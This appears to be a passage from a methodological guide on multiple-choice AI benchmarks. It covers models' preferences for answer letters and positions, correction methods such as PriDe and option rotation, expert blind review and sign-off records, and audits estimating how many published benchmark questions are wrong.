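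They concluded that a preference for certain letters was the main cause. Some models also preferred certain positions in the list of options, but this varied by model and task. Models trained on the same data often favoured different letters, so the training data can't be the whole explanation.

Removing the letters also changed how the open models were scored, from the probability of a letter to the probability of an option's text. Part of the drop in bias may come from that change. Later evidence is mixed on whether letters or positions matter more. Zhu and colleagues tested 20 small reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In one test, they reordered the letters and kept the correct answer first in the list. In another, they moved the correct answer and kept the letters in order. Changing the letters had the larger effect on 18 of the models, which suggests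 that letters matter more, although a list labelled D, A, B, C may also disrupt a model's answers in other ways. Ovcharov, by contrast, found that a tendency to avoid the first option hardly changed when he used digits or Cyrillic letters as labels, which points to position as the cause.

Benchmark makers don't have to settle whether a model's bias comes from an option's letter or its place, because moving an option in an ordinary list changes both. But they can't remove the bias by never putting the correct answer at one particular letter, because models differ in which position they favor. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to pick the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to pick the last.

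### How PriDe corrects for the preference

Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order didn't reduce its bias, and asking it to reason first reduced it only slightly. Zheng and colleagues therefore developed PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), which corrects the model's probabilities afterwards. It treats the probability of a letter as the product of two things: the model's general preference for that letter, called the prior, and its belief that the option next to it is correct. It works as follows:

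1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation. The options move along one place each time, so each appears once at every letter.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has been at every letter once, so the content affects all the averages equally and any difference between them comes from the letters.
3. Turn these averages back into probabilities and average them over the sampled questions. The result is the prior.
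4. Ask the remaining questions once each, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

For example, suppose the prior is 40% for B and 20% for each of the others. On a new question, the model gives A 30%, B 40%, C 20% and D 10%. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, so the corrected answer is A instead of B.

PriDe doesn't need the answer key, and with four options it takes only about 15% more model calls than asking each question once. But it needs the model's probabilities for the options, which many companies don't provide. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues estimated these probabilities by sampling 100 answers.

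PriDe also applies the same prior to every question, which limits what it can fix. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show this by splitting the bias into two parts. If a model sticks to one option in all four rotations, it picks each letter exactly once. Only questions on which its answer changes can make the letter counts uneven, so:

unevenness of the letter counts = flip rate × positional skew

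The unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations, and the positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares on those questions alone. Models with the same unevenness can have different flip rates. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.05 has an unevenness of 0.02, as does a model with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.20.

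Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method that asks each question in one order and again in reverse, then chooses the option with the highest product of its two probabilities. These are averages for open models on benchmarks with at least three options:

| Method | Change in accuracy as the key moves between letters | Pairs of models that swap rank between rotations | Gain in accuracy | Rise in questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation |
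|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Reversed order | 8.2 points | 10.6% | 2.8 points | 6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversed order | 5.3 points | 10.6% | 2.9 points | 6.6 points |

PriDe mainly makes the models favour particular letters less, and they still change their answers about as often as before. Reversing the order of the options cuts the number of questions with changing answers by about a third, and fewer models change rank. But about two in five of the answers that stop changing settle on a wrong option, so fewer changed answers are an improvement only if accuracy rises too.

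### How small format changes reordered leaderboards

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested whether such effects changed the ranking of 11 open models on MMLU. Small changes to the format moved some models by up to eight places. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 41.8% when every correct answer was at A and 75.1% when every correct answer was at C.

Less extreme changes also affected the ranking. Shuffling the options in three subjects moved Yi-6B from third place to ninth, though those subjects together have only about 300 questions, and the eighth-placed model was ahead by 0.3 points, or one question. On the full benchmark, Yi-6B fell to seventh or eighth when the researchers replaced the letters with rare symbols, or when they scored each option separately without showing the model the others. Changing the wording of the instructions hardly affected the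 ranking.

All these models are now old, and testers usually scored them by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, without letting the models write anything. *Look at the Text* (2024) argued that models trained to follow instructions are more robust when testers read their written answers instead of comparing letter probabilities.

### How much of the effect remains

The best reasoning models now show almost no effect on questions that they find easy. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, which has five options per question. He tested the original order and one shuffled order. These are five of the results:

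| Model | Original order | Shuffled order | Questions right in only one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 25 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 259 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 308 |

The last two are small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Their total scores barely changed, even though 25% to 30% of their individual results did. Ku attributes this to randomness, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. That alone is weak evidence, since a model with a strong preference for A would show the same pattern if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters in both orders. Two other results are better evidence of randomness. The models didn't choose any letter significantly more often than the others, and when he asked each question five times,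 the small models gave the same answer every time on fewer than half of the questions.

Zhu and colleagues found much larger effects on GPQA Diamond, where their models' answers were less certain. They averaged each score over 64 runs, and repeating an identical test changed a score by at most 0.7 points. Moving every correct answer from A to another letter changed the scores by 1.1 to 12.4 points. The change was more than seven points for most of the smallest models (about 1.5 billion parameters) and three to six points for the four models with 32 billion.

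Both studies tested QwQ-32B. Moving the correct answers changed its GPQA score by 3.4 points but didn't change its score on the law test. Two differences between the tests probably explain this. Ku compared two mixed orders, so a preference for one letter would mostly cancel out, while Zhu and colleagues put all the correct answers in the same position. The law questions were also easier for the model, so it had fewer occasions to rely on such a preference.

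Ok and colleagues' results support the second explanation. Among their 41 open models, the more accurate ones changed their answers much less often (rank correlation −0.95), and most changes occurred on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities. High accuracy also limits how many answers can change, because a model that changes its answer to a question must get it wrong at least once. A model that averages 96% accuracy over four rotations gets 4% of its answers wrong, so it can change its answer on at most 16% of the questions.

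They also tested three recent OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions, allowing only a one-letter reply. To separate the effect of order from ordinary randomness, they asked the questions in the first order twice:

| Model | Answers that differed when the order stayed the same | Answers that differed when the order changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

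Only GPT-6 Luna was clearly affected by the order, and none of the three showed a detectable preference for a letter. Without the repeated run, a tester might have blamed the order for all the changes.

Answer placement now seems to change the best models' overall scores on familiar benchmarks by a fraction of a point, but it can still change small models' scores by several points. It might matter again for the best models on a new benchmark where they are unsure of many answers, though no one seems to have published measurements of that.

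The order of the options can also change individual answers while the total stays almost the same. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested one model on questions about social bias that included an "unknown" option. Using a single order instead of all three changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points, but on 7.8% of the questions, whether the model answered or abstained depended on the order of the options.

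### What each remedy costs

Here is what four remedies would do for the model that knows 60% of the answers and otherwise picks B, on a four-option test:

| Remedy | Calls per question | Expected score | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the key in each subtask | 1 | 70% | The questions the model doesn't know may still favour one letter |
| Shuffle at random and record the seed | 1 | 70% | The score depends on the luck of one shuffle |
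| Average over every rotation | 4 | 70% | The score still includes lucky guesses |
| Give credit only if every rotation is right | 4 | 60% | One careless slip loses the point |

Benchmark makers should balance the answer key within each subtask as well as overall, which takes almost no effort. Suppose B is correct for 40% of the mechanics questions and 10% of the optics questions, but the key is balanced across the whole benchmark. The model in the example would score 76% in mechanics and 64% in optics, although it knows both subjects equally well. Benchmark makers can avoid this by making each letter correct equally often in every subtask and assigning the questions to letters at random.

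Random shuffling takes just as little work. Anyone with the same software and the same seed, the number that starts the random generator, can recreate the order. Ovcharov didn't save a reproducible seed when he shuffled options to filter his questions, so other researchers can't repeat the selection exactly, although he published the resulting set.

On a benchmark as small as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a score can depend heavily on how the answers happen to be shuffled. The model in the example would pick B without knowing the answer about 79 times, so its score could vary by about ±4 points from one shuffle to another. Balancing the answer key exactly would reduce this only to about ±3 points. Testers should therefore give every model the answer options in the same order.

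Testing every rotation removes this luck, because a model that always picks B on a question gets exactly one of the four rotations right. For GPQA Diamond, this takes 792 calls instead of 198, while testing all 24 orders would take 4,752. With ten options there are ten rotations but more than 3.6 million orders, so only rotation is practical.

Rotation also improves the choices-only test. If a model's picks don't depend on the content of the options, its accuracies with the key at A, B, C and D must add up to 100%, so they average 25%. Any average clearly above 25% must therefore come from the content. Ovcharov used this to separate preferences for certain letters from real clues in the options.

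Requiring a correct answer in every rotation removes nearly all credit for guessing. A model that always picks B can't pass, and a random guesser passes a four-option question once in 256 attempts. But the rule also penalizes occasional slips. A model that knows the answer but makes an unrelated slip 2% of the time will pass all four rotations 92% of the time, and all ten rotations of a ten-option question only 82% of the time. Scores on tests with different numbers of options are therefore hard to compare. It is more informative to publish this score alongside ordinary accuracy and to repeat one order, as Ok and colleagues did, to measure how often slips happen.

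None of these remedies fixes a faulty question. If the correct answer is the longest option, a model that always picks the longest option will get the question right in every rotation. Reordering the options also doesn't correct a wrong answer key.

Developers can also reduce this preference through training. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to give consistent answers when the options are reordered. The method reduced the bias in three models. Benchmark makers can't rely on this, since they have to test models that other people trained.

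### Questions that shuffling breaks

Some options depend on the order of the list. "All of the above" is meaningless at the top, and "both A and B" refers to different options after a shuffle, which can make the recorded key wrong. Before their shuffling test, Alzahrani and colleagues checked three MMLU subjects by hand and rewrote such questions. Benchmark makers can do the same or exclude these questions from shuffling. Options such as "i and iii" can be shuffled if the numbered statements are in the stem, because those statements don't move.

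Shuffling numerical options breaks the rule that they should run in ascending order. Writers can keep the order and still move the correct answer by changing a distractor. In the question about the sealed flask, the options are 0.40, 1.06, 1.20 and 1.36 kg/m³, and the correct answer is C. Someone who multiplies by three instead of dividing will get 3.60. If the writer replaces 0.40 with that number, the options are still in ascending order and the correct answer moves to B.

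## What does expert sign-off involve, and what does agreement prove?

Expert sign-off is a qualified reviewer's recorded decision that a question may enter a benchmark. The label "expert-validated" can cover very different amounts of work. One reviewer may spend three minutes reading a question with the answer beside it, while another spends an hour trying to solve it. The second review is much better evidence that the answer key is right.

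### Why seeing the key invites assent

Suppose that, for the question about the car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h, the writer wrongly recorded 45 km/h as the key and explained that 45 is halfway between 30 and 60. A reviewer who sees the key and explanation from the start only has to decide whether they look reasonable, and a tired one may well approve them. A reviewer who has to answer first will get 40 km/h and then discover that the key is different.

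A reviewer who sees the answer key only has to look for something wrong with it, which is easier than finding the answer. Reading the writer's explanation makes a mistake harder to notice, because the reviewer follows the same reasoning that led to it. Objecting also takes more effort than approving, because the reviewer has to justify an objection.

It is unclear how strong this effect is among benchmark reviewers. A project could measure it by mixing questions with wrong answer keys in with sound ones, showing the keys to half the reviewers, and counting how many errors each half catches.

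The alternative is blind answering, in which the expert answers the question without seeing the key. Benchmark makers can combine it with several other kinds of review:

| Form of review | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and approving with the key in view | Unclear wording, duplicates, off-topic questions, implausible distractors | Wrong keys that look plausible |
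| Blind answering | Wrong keys, second right answers, missing information | Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the writer, and lucky matches |
| Revision followed by a second review | Repairs that failed or added a new fault | Faults that only the last reviewer notices, if nobody revises again |
| Adjudication by a third expert | Cases where the writer or the first reviewer was wrong | Errors on which the first two agreed |
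| Trial with skilled non-experts | Questions that outsiders can look up, or work out from the options | Wrong keys, because low scores are what the writers hope for |

If two experts in a blind review independently choose the same distractor, the key is probably wrong or that distractor is also defensible. The question is more likely to be unclear or too hard for them if they choose different distractors.

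Reviewing a question with the answer key visible is still useful, because an expert who solves the question in a minute may not look closely at the distractors. A sensible order is for the expert to answer first, then see the key and the explanation, and then comment on the whole question.

### How GPQA's experts checked each other

For GPQA, one specialist wrote each question and another in the same field tried to answer it without seeing the writer's answer. The writer could then revise the question once before a third specialist tried it. Three skilled non-experts also attempted each question.

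The expert validators chose the recorded answer 65% of the time. Rein's team read all the validators' comments and found that in a quarter of the remaining cases, the validator admitted or described making a mistake. Counting those cases, about 9% of the total, as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

The first 65 points are better evidence than the last nine because the validators chose their answers without knowing the key but admitted their mistakes after learning it, when it was easier to agree. A physics question about Kraus operators, which describe how a process such as noise changes a quantum state, shows the risk. The first validator blamed their wrong answer on carelessness and added, "I liked the question a lot." The second pointed out that the question wrongly referred to the Kraus operators of a state, when only the process has them. The team revised questions only after the first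 validation, so the wording stayed the same.

The question also contained a wrong formula. A physicist later told Rein that the intended answer was still recognisable because only it met certain general mathematical conditions. Experts can therefore agree with the answer key even when the question contains mistakes.

The 74% could also be too low. Some validators presumably made mistakes that they didn't recognise or mention, and even experts in the same subfield know different things.

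For GPQA Diamond, the team kept questions that both validators answered correctly, and those that one answered correctly if the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% as the experts' score on Diamond, but NYU's page, where Rein explains the figure, gives it for the complete set. The validators almost certainly did better on Diamond, because the team chose its questions partly on the basis of their correct answers.

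Comparing a model's Diamond score with 65% therefore probably overstates the model's lead over experts. The validators' results on Diamond wouldn't be a fair comparison either, because those results helped determine which questions were included. A fair human score would need experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

The non-experts' score of 34% helps show that the questions have real answers. If the answer keys were random, experts and non-experts would both score about 25%. The experts' large lead therefore means that many of the keys reflect specialist knowledge, although it doesn't show which ones.

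### What two hours of checking costs

GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. By Rein's rough figures, each question took about two hours of paid time: 30 minutes for writing, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validations, and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert trials. The non-experts actually spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly because the team offered large bonuses for correct answers.

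By this budget, half the time went to the non-experts and only a quarter to expert checking. Each question cost about $200, so the total would pay for about 600 questions. Divided among the 198 questions in Diamond, the total is about $600 each. A third blind expert would have added only about $25 per question, which seems cheap for a benchmark that companies cite in their model releases.

Blind answering costs much more when questions take longer. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes research tasks that should take a scientist at least three to five hours. At GPQA's hourly rate, one blind solution would cost $300 to $500. Two such solutions for each of 200 tasks would cost at least $120,000, as much as all of GPQA. This expense is probably one reason reviewers of very hard questions usually read the solution instead of producing their own.

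### Agreement as a ceiling on scores

Rein argues that the agreement rate gives a rough ceiling on meaningful scores. If experts can confirm the answer keys for 74% of the questions, a model with excellent scientific knowledge should get those right. Gains above 74% may come from questions with wrong keys, so they are weaker evidence of better scientific knowledge. Differences between models below the ceiling are still meaningful if models learn to answer the sound questions first.

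Guessing raises the ceiling a little. If a share *q* of the questions is sound and each has *m* options, a model that knows every sound answer and guesses on the rest should score:

ceiling = *q* + (1 − *q*) / *m*

For GPQA's complete set, this gives 0.74 + 0.26 / 4 = 0.805, or about 80%.

A model can pass even this level if it can predict writers' mistakes, as the physicist did with the Kraus question. Rein points out that this skill is useful, but most readers don't think a science score measures it.

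The ceiling hardly mattered when GPQA appeared in November 2023. GPT-4 scored 39% then, according to Wang and colleagues, and two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. Later scores are mostly for Diamond, where the ceiling should be higher. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions are sound, and guesses that the share is near the top of that range.

Recent scores suggest that he was right. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results page, which stopped adding new models because the benchmark is saturated, is 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions. Working backwards from that score, the formula gives (1 − 0.9545) / 0.75 = 6%, so only about 12 questions could have keys that a model can't predict. More keys could be wrong only if the model had memorised them or anticipated the writers' mistakes. Both are possible, so the high score is good but not conclusive evidence that the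 keys are right.

Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it set aside 10% as possibly faulty when it estimated how many were still out of reach in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. This margin is sensible because nobody has found all the errors in a benchmark.

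### Agreement by luck and by shared mistakes

If two validators guess independently on a four-option question, the chance that both match the key is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. A team that accepts every question both validators get right will therefore accept about six of every 100 questions on which both guessed. If both can rule out the same two distractors and guess between the remaining options, the chance rises to 1 in 4. Requiring a third validator to match as well lowers the chance to 1 in 64 if all three guess among four options, but only to 1 in 8 if all three can rule out those two distractors.

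Shared mistakes are a bigger danger than luck. Suppose, for illustration, that 26% of a set's questions have a wrong key, that validators match the key 65% of the time overall, and that they answer independently. The share of faulty questions among those that both validators match depends heavily on why they match:

| Chance that a validator matches a wrong key | Faulty questions that both match | Sound questions that both match | Faulty share of those that pass |
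|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 1.6% of the set | 46% of the set | 3% |
| 60% (a shared misconception) | 9.4% of the set | 33% of the set | 22% |

Two rounds of blind answering remove nearly all the faulty questions in the first case but barely help in the second, because the validators learned the same mistake as the writer. Adding validators from the same department may not help much either, so it is better to choose people who trained elsewhere or use the knowledge in a different job.

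Rein thinks that such false agreement is rare in GPQA, but he says this is only an intuition. The only check he could think of was to have writers and validators talk through every question and compare how they understood it. Validators could also write a sentence or two of reasoning with each blind answer. If a validator reaches the keyed answer by different reasoning from the writer's, someone should check whether both lines of reasoning are valid.

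### What Cohen's kappa adds

When reviewers approve or reject questions instead of answering them, the raw agreement rate can be very misleading. If almost every question passes, two reviewers will agree most of the time whatever they do. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each approves. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much as expected by chance.

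Suppose two reviewers check 1,000 questions. Each approves 95% of them, and they agree on 91%:

| | Reviewer 2 approves | Reviewer 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 approves | 905 | 45 | 950 |
| Reviewer 1 rejects | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If two reviewers each approve 95% of the questions, by chance they would both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 90.5%. With an observed agreement of 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05. If each reviewer had approved half of the questions, the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

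The "Reviewer 2 rejects" column shows that Reviewer 1 approved 45 of the 50 questions Reviewer 2 rejected. The reviewers may be rejecting sound questions for personal reasons, in which case the set could be fine. Or the set may contain many faults, with each reviewer noticing only a few. If every rejection were justified and the two reviewers found faults independently, an overlap of 5 would suggest about 50 × 50 / 5 = 500 faulty questions, half of the set.

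Distinguishing these cases takes a third expert, because kappa is the same for both. Only 95 questions received at least one rejection, so the expert could examine them all. Kappa is also unstable when rejections are rare, because a few questions can change it a lot. Benchmark makers should therefore publish the whole table and not just the 91% agreement rate, which is nearly useless by itself.

When validators answer blind, kappa equals the agreement rate corrected for guessing if the keys and the validators' choices are both spread evenly over the answer letters. Under that assumption, GPQA's adjusted 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.65.

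### HLE's review before release

*Humanity's Last Exam* describes a review in which experts mainly read questions and approved them. The project logged over 70,000 attempts to write questions that the leading models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that expert review and revision reduced these to about 6,000 candidates. The organisers then approved 2,500 for the public set and kept others private.

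In the first round, reviewers with a graduate degree picked submissions in their own field, scored them from 0 to 5, and told the writers how to improve them. Each question received one to three reviews. In the second round, the organisers and the best first-round reviewers read the earlier comments and scored the questions again, and the organisers gave the final approval.

Reviewers were told that a first-round review should take about three to five minutes. They had the answer and the writer's explanation, and were asked to check whether the answer made sense, unless they lacked the background or solving the question would take more than five minutes. They could choose "Unsure" if the answer didn't convince them. This process is good at finding questions that are vague, subjective or easy to look up, but much worse at finding wrong answer keys, especially on questions that are supposed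 to be extremely hard.

The model filter made that weakness more serious. A capable model will usually be marked wrong on a question with a wrong key, so such questions tend to pass the filter. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models were marked wrong on all of these. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent for review, or 16%. The 3% is invented, and many attempts were probably new versions of the same question, but the filter could easily multiply the share of wrong keys several times over.

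The organisers did check some questions more thoroughly. Before release, experts audited two samples of 300 questions each, and the writers could reply to objections. The organisers used the first audit to find and fix common problems, and the second to estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. They also offered rewards for reports of errors after release, and people found some.

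In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate depended on how disputes were adjudicated. It was 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, and 18% with several reviewers and a reply from the question's writer. The organisers attribute the difference to knowledge that a single reviewer can lack, and mention cases in which one reviewer found a decades-old paper that settled the answer. But writers who defend their own questions may also persuade reviewers who were right to object. A third expert with no stake in the question could help tell which had happened, if they answered it before reading the argument.

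### Signing off questions that models drafted

Models can draft questions far faster than experts can check them, so the checking becomes the main safeguard. For *TSNBench* (Debnath, Bujosa and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote 1,326 multiple-choice questions from 83 research papers. The questions cover time-sensitive networking, a set of standards that guarantee on-time delivery of data in systems such as cars and factories.

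Five experts reviewed the drafts. Three were senior professors with over 15 years of research experience, and two were postdoctoral researchers with over eight. They could accept, revise or reject a question, or mark it as doubtful. The reviewer checked doubtful questions against the source paper. If that didn't settle the doubt, the question went to other experts for a group decision, and the team discarded it if the experts couldn't agree.

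The experts removed 387 questions (29%) and revised 185 (14%), leaving 939. They changed or rejected about 43% of the drafts, which is strong evidence that model-drafted questions need expert review. It doesn't mean that 43% had wrong answer keys, because reviewers also rejected duplicates and questions that depended too heavily on one paper, and they revised some only for grammar.

The removals are also weak evidence of how many errors remain. To be accepted, a question needed a correct key and an accurate explanation, so the reviewers evidently saw the key while judging both. A second expert seems to have been consulted only when the first had doubts, so mistakes the first made confidently may have gone unchecked. A different expert could answer 100 random questions from the final set without seeing the key, which would give a useful estimate of the remaining errors.

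Experts can also overlook how easy a question is for outsiders. One of the published examples asks what the abbreviation TAS stands for. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 67% on the final set. Much of the material may be basic, or the options may give answers away. Testing the questions on network engineers from another specialty would help show why the score was so high.

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) used experts for a spot check instead. A model wrote multiple-choice questions about US military doctrine and defence news, and GPT-5 discarded those it rated as invalid or too easy. Five practitioners from a defence company then audited 200 of the remaining 973, along with 200 open-ended questions. They checked for properties such as factual accuracy, clarity and a single right option.

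All 400 passed. With no failures among 200 multiple-choice questions, the true failure rate is probably below about 1.5% (by a rule of thumb, three divided by the sample size). But a question could fail one criterion and still pass, so a question with two right answers could pass if it had no other fault. A benchmark should make some criteria compulsory, such as having a correct key, because a question with a wrong key is unusable even if it is well written.

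### FrontierScience and short answers

OpenAI's FrontierScience uses free-response questions rather than multiple-choice ones. Its Olympiad questions require a number, a formula or a short phrase, and its research tasks require longer answers, which a model grades with a ten-point checklist. The writers submit a full solution with each question or task.

At least one independent expert reviewed every Olympiad question, and at least two reviewed every research task. Reviewers saw the answer and solution along with the question. If the writer and a reviewer disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or discard the question. Other experts then went through the whole set. The team had over 500 Olympiad questions and 200 research tasks. It published 100 of the questions and 60 of the tasks, and kept the rest private to help detect contamination.

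Wang and colleagues required more reviews for the research tasks because the questions are more open and the checklists are a newer, less precise way to grade. It makes sense to spend reviewers' time where errors are more likely. A weakness of the consensus rule is that two people can reach a consensus because one is right, or because one is more senior or more stubborn, and the final decision doesn't show which.

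Short answers would make blind review more informative. Two experts who guess on a four-option question will both match the key one time in 16, but they will almost never both guess the same formula. Reviewers would also have no distractors to check, but they would have to decide which other forms of the answer deserve credit, a problem multiple choice mostly avoids.

### Who counts as an expert?

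Most projects use degrees to decide who is qualified because they are easy to check. But a doctorate in physics doesn't qualify someone to check every physics question, and HLE covers more than a hundred subjects. Its reviewers could choose questions in their own field and skip those they couldn't judge. This is sensible, but a very specialised question may go to the reviewer who is most confident instead of the one who knows most.

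Descriptions of experts can be vague even in careful papers. FrontierScience's research tasks come from professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral candidates, although a caption in the paper describes them all as having doctorates. Its Olympiad questions cover physics, chemistry and biology, and were written by 42 former medalists and national team coaches with 108 medals between them. The competitions listed in the paper are in physics, astronomy and chemistry, so the medals don't show whether the biology questions are good.

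The right expert also depends on what the score is meant to show. A professor can judge well whether a statement about network theory is true, but a technician may be better at judging whether anyone would configure a network that way. Benchmark developers can test candidate reviewers by giving them some questions with well-established answers, mixed with others that contain planted errors. If a reviewer catches only 12 of 20 planted errors, their approval is weak evidence, even if they have strong credentials.

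### Pay and incentives

Rein found it hard to recruit people with deep expertise even at almost $100 an hour. Most already had good jobs and didn't need the money, so he had to rely on their interest in the project. Lower pay would presumably make recruiting harder and leave a project with whoever is available.

What a project rewards matters as well as how much it pays. GPQA paid non-experts bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to try hard and made their low scores more convincing. HLE offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. These incentives attracted many contributors but rewarded them for getting questions accepted. Models had to answer a question incorrectly before it could be accepted, and a subtle error in the answer key could help it meet that requirement.

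Reviewers who earn a fixed fee per question make more money per hour by approving quickly. Paying by the hour removes that incentive, and a bonus for each confirmed error gives them a reason to look for faults. A third person should decide whether each error is real, or reviewers could earn bonuses by inventing objections. Park and colleagues did not pay their evaluators separately for each question, which avoids rewarding either hasty approval or invented objections but leaves evaluators little reason beyond goodwill to spend long on a difficult question.

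### When experts really disagree

Experts sometimes disagree even though none of them has made a mistake. Physicians often disagree about complex cases, and historians may weigh the same evidence differently. Averaging their votes doesn't produce a correct answer. If three of five cardiologists prefer one treatment and the answer key records it, the question measures whether a model agrees with a small majority.

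Writers can often fix this by narrowing the question. They can ask which treatment a named guideline recommends instead of which treatment is best. HLE's instructions suggest adding "as of 2024" to legal questions and exclude questions about morality. Narrowing a question makes its answer key defensible, but a question about a guideline tests knowledge of that guideline instead of clinical judgment.

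HLE's organisers also note that some writers wanted the most plausible of the listed options, while some reviewers were looking for a perfect answer. Those reviewers objected to keys that the writers could defend. Such questions should explicitly ask for the most plausible option, and reviewers need to know the standard before they start. Other HLE questions draw on the writers' own unpublished experiments. An outside expert may be unable to confirm the key to such a question, so the expert's approval or disagreement is weak evidence about whether the key is correct.

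The simplest policy is to discard questions experts can't agree on, as TSNBench and FrontierScience do. This makes the answer key more reliable but changes what the benchmark covers. A medical benchmark built this way will contain mostly settled facts, so a high score won't show that a model can handle cases on which specialists disagree. Benchmark makers should report how many questions they discarded from each subtask, so that readers can see where the gaps are.

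### What a sign-off record should contain

A list of reviewers' names and degrees isn't enough to judge a sign-off. Here is an invented record for an early version of the question about air in a sealed container, before the writer added the word "rigid":

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Heat and gases 14, version 1 |
| First reviewer | R07, physics teacher, no connection to the writer |
| Blind answer | B, fairly confident, 3 minutes, no web search or AI |
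| Comment after seeing the key | C is right only if the container can't expand |
| Decision | Revise |
| Change | The writer adds "rigid" (version 2) |
| Second reviewer | R12, laboratory physicist, no connection to the writer |
| Blind answer | C, certain, 2 minutes, no web search or AI |
| Final decision | Accept version 2, adjudication unnecessary |

The sign-off record should include the question's version number, because an approval covers only the wording the reviewer saw. If someone later changes a distractor, the question needs another review. The record should also include the time spent, which helps show whether the reviewer worked through the question or only glanced at it. If a third expert settles a dispute, the record should include that expert's blind answer and reasons.

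Benchmark developers now need to record whether reviewers used AI. If a reviewer copies a leading model's answer, the sign-off is evidence of how the model answers rather than an independent human check. If other reviewers do the same, they will agree far more often than they would have independently. Later models from the same company may then score well partly because reviewers relied on an earlier one to approve the answer key.

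Benchmark makers can protect reviewers' privacy by using codes instead of names in published review records. They can also leave out the questions and answer letters so that the records don't reveal the answer key. Even these limited records would let outsiders calculate agreement for each subtask and see which questions entered the benchmark with only one person's approval.

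## How many published questions are wrong, and how are the errors found?

Even careful review misses some bad questions, and many benchmarks had little review. In audits of well-known benchmarks, estimates of the share of bad questions range from about 6% to nearly 30%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the auditors looked at different subjects and counted different things as errors.

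### MMLU-Redux

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They called the resulting set of 5,700 labelled questions MMLU-Redux. Where possible, the experts traced a question to its original source. They asked whether the question was clear, then whether the options were clear, then how many options were correct, and finally whether the key matched. This gives five types of error:

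| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | The stem refers to "the company mentioned in question 21" |
| Unclear options | "Atlantic" and "Ocean" appear as two separate options |
| No correct answer | The stem asks who won the 2020–21 Champions League, but Chelsea isn't an option |
| Several correct answers | The stem asks which country is in both Europe and Asia, and the options include Russia and Turkey |
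| Wrong key | The stem describes a virus that spreads globally, but the key isn't "pandemic" |

The experts found errors in more than 9% of the sample, but Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors. The sample has 100 questions per subject, but the subjects differ in size, so the estimate has to weight each subject by its number of questions. For example, if 30% of the questions are wrong in a subject with 100 questions and 5% are wrong in a subject with 900, the simple average is 17.5%, but only 7.5% of the 1,000 questions are wrong.

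Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. About a third had the wrong key, often on easy questions, which suggests mistakes in copying the answers from the textbook's quiz. For one question about preventing Ebola outbreaks, the answer marked correct is to send European and American army teams to West Africa. The error rate was 26% in logical fallacies and more than 20% in college chemistry. In chemistry, software had sometimes turned the second line of a question into option A and dropped option D. Some MMLU questions lost their correct answer when their five options were cut to four.

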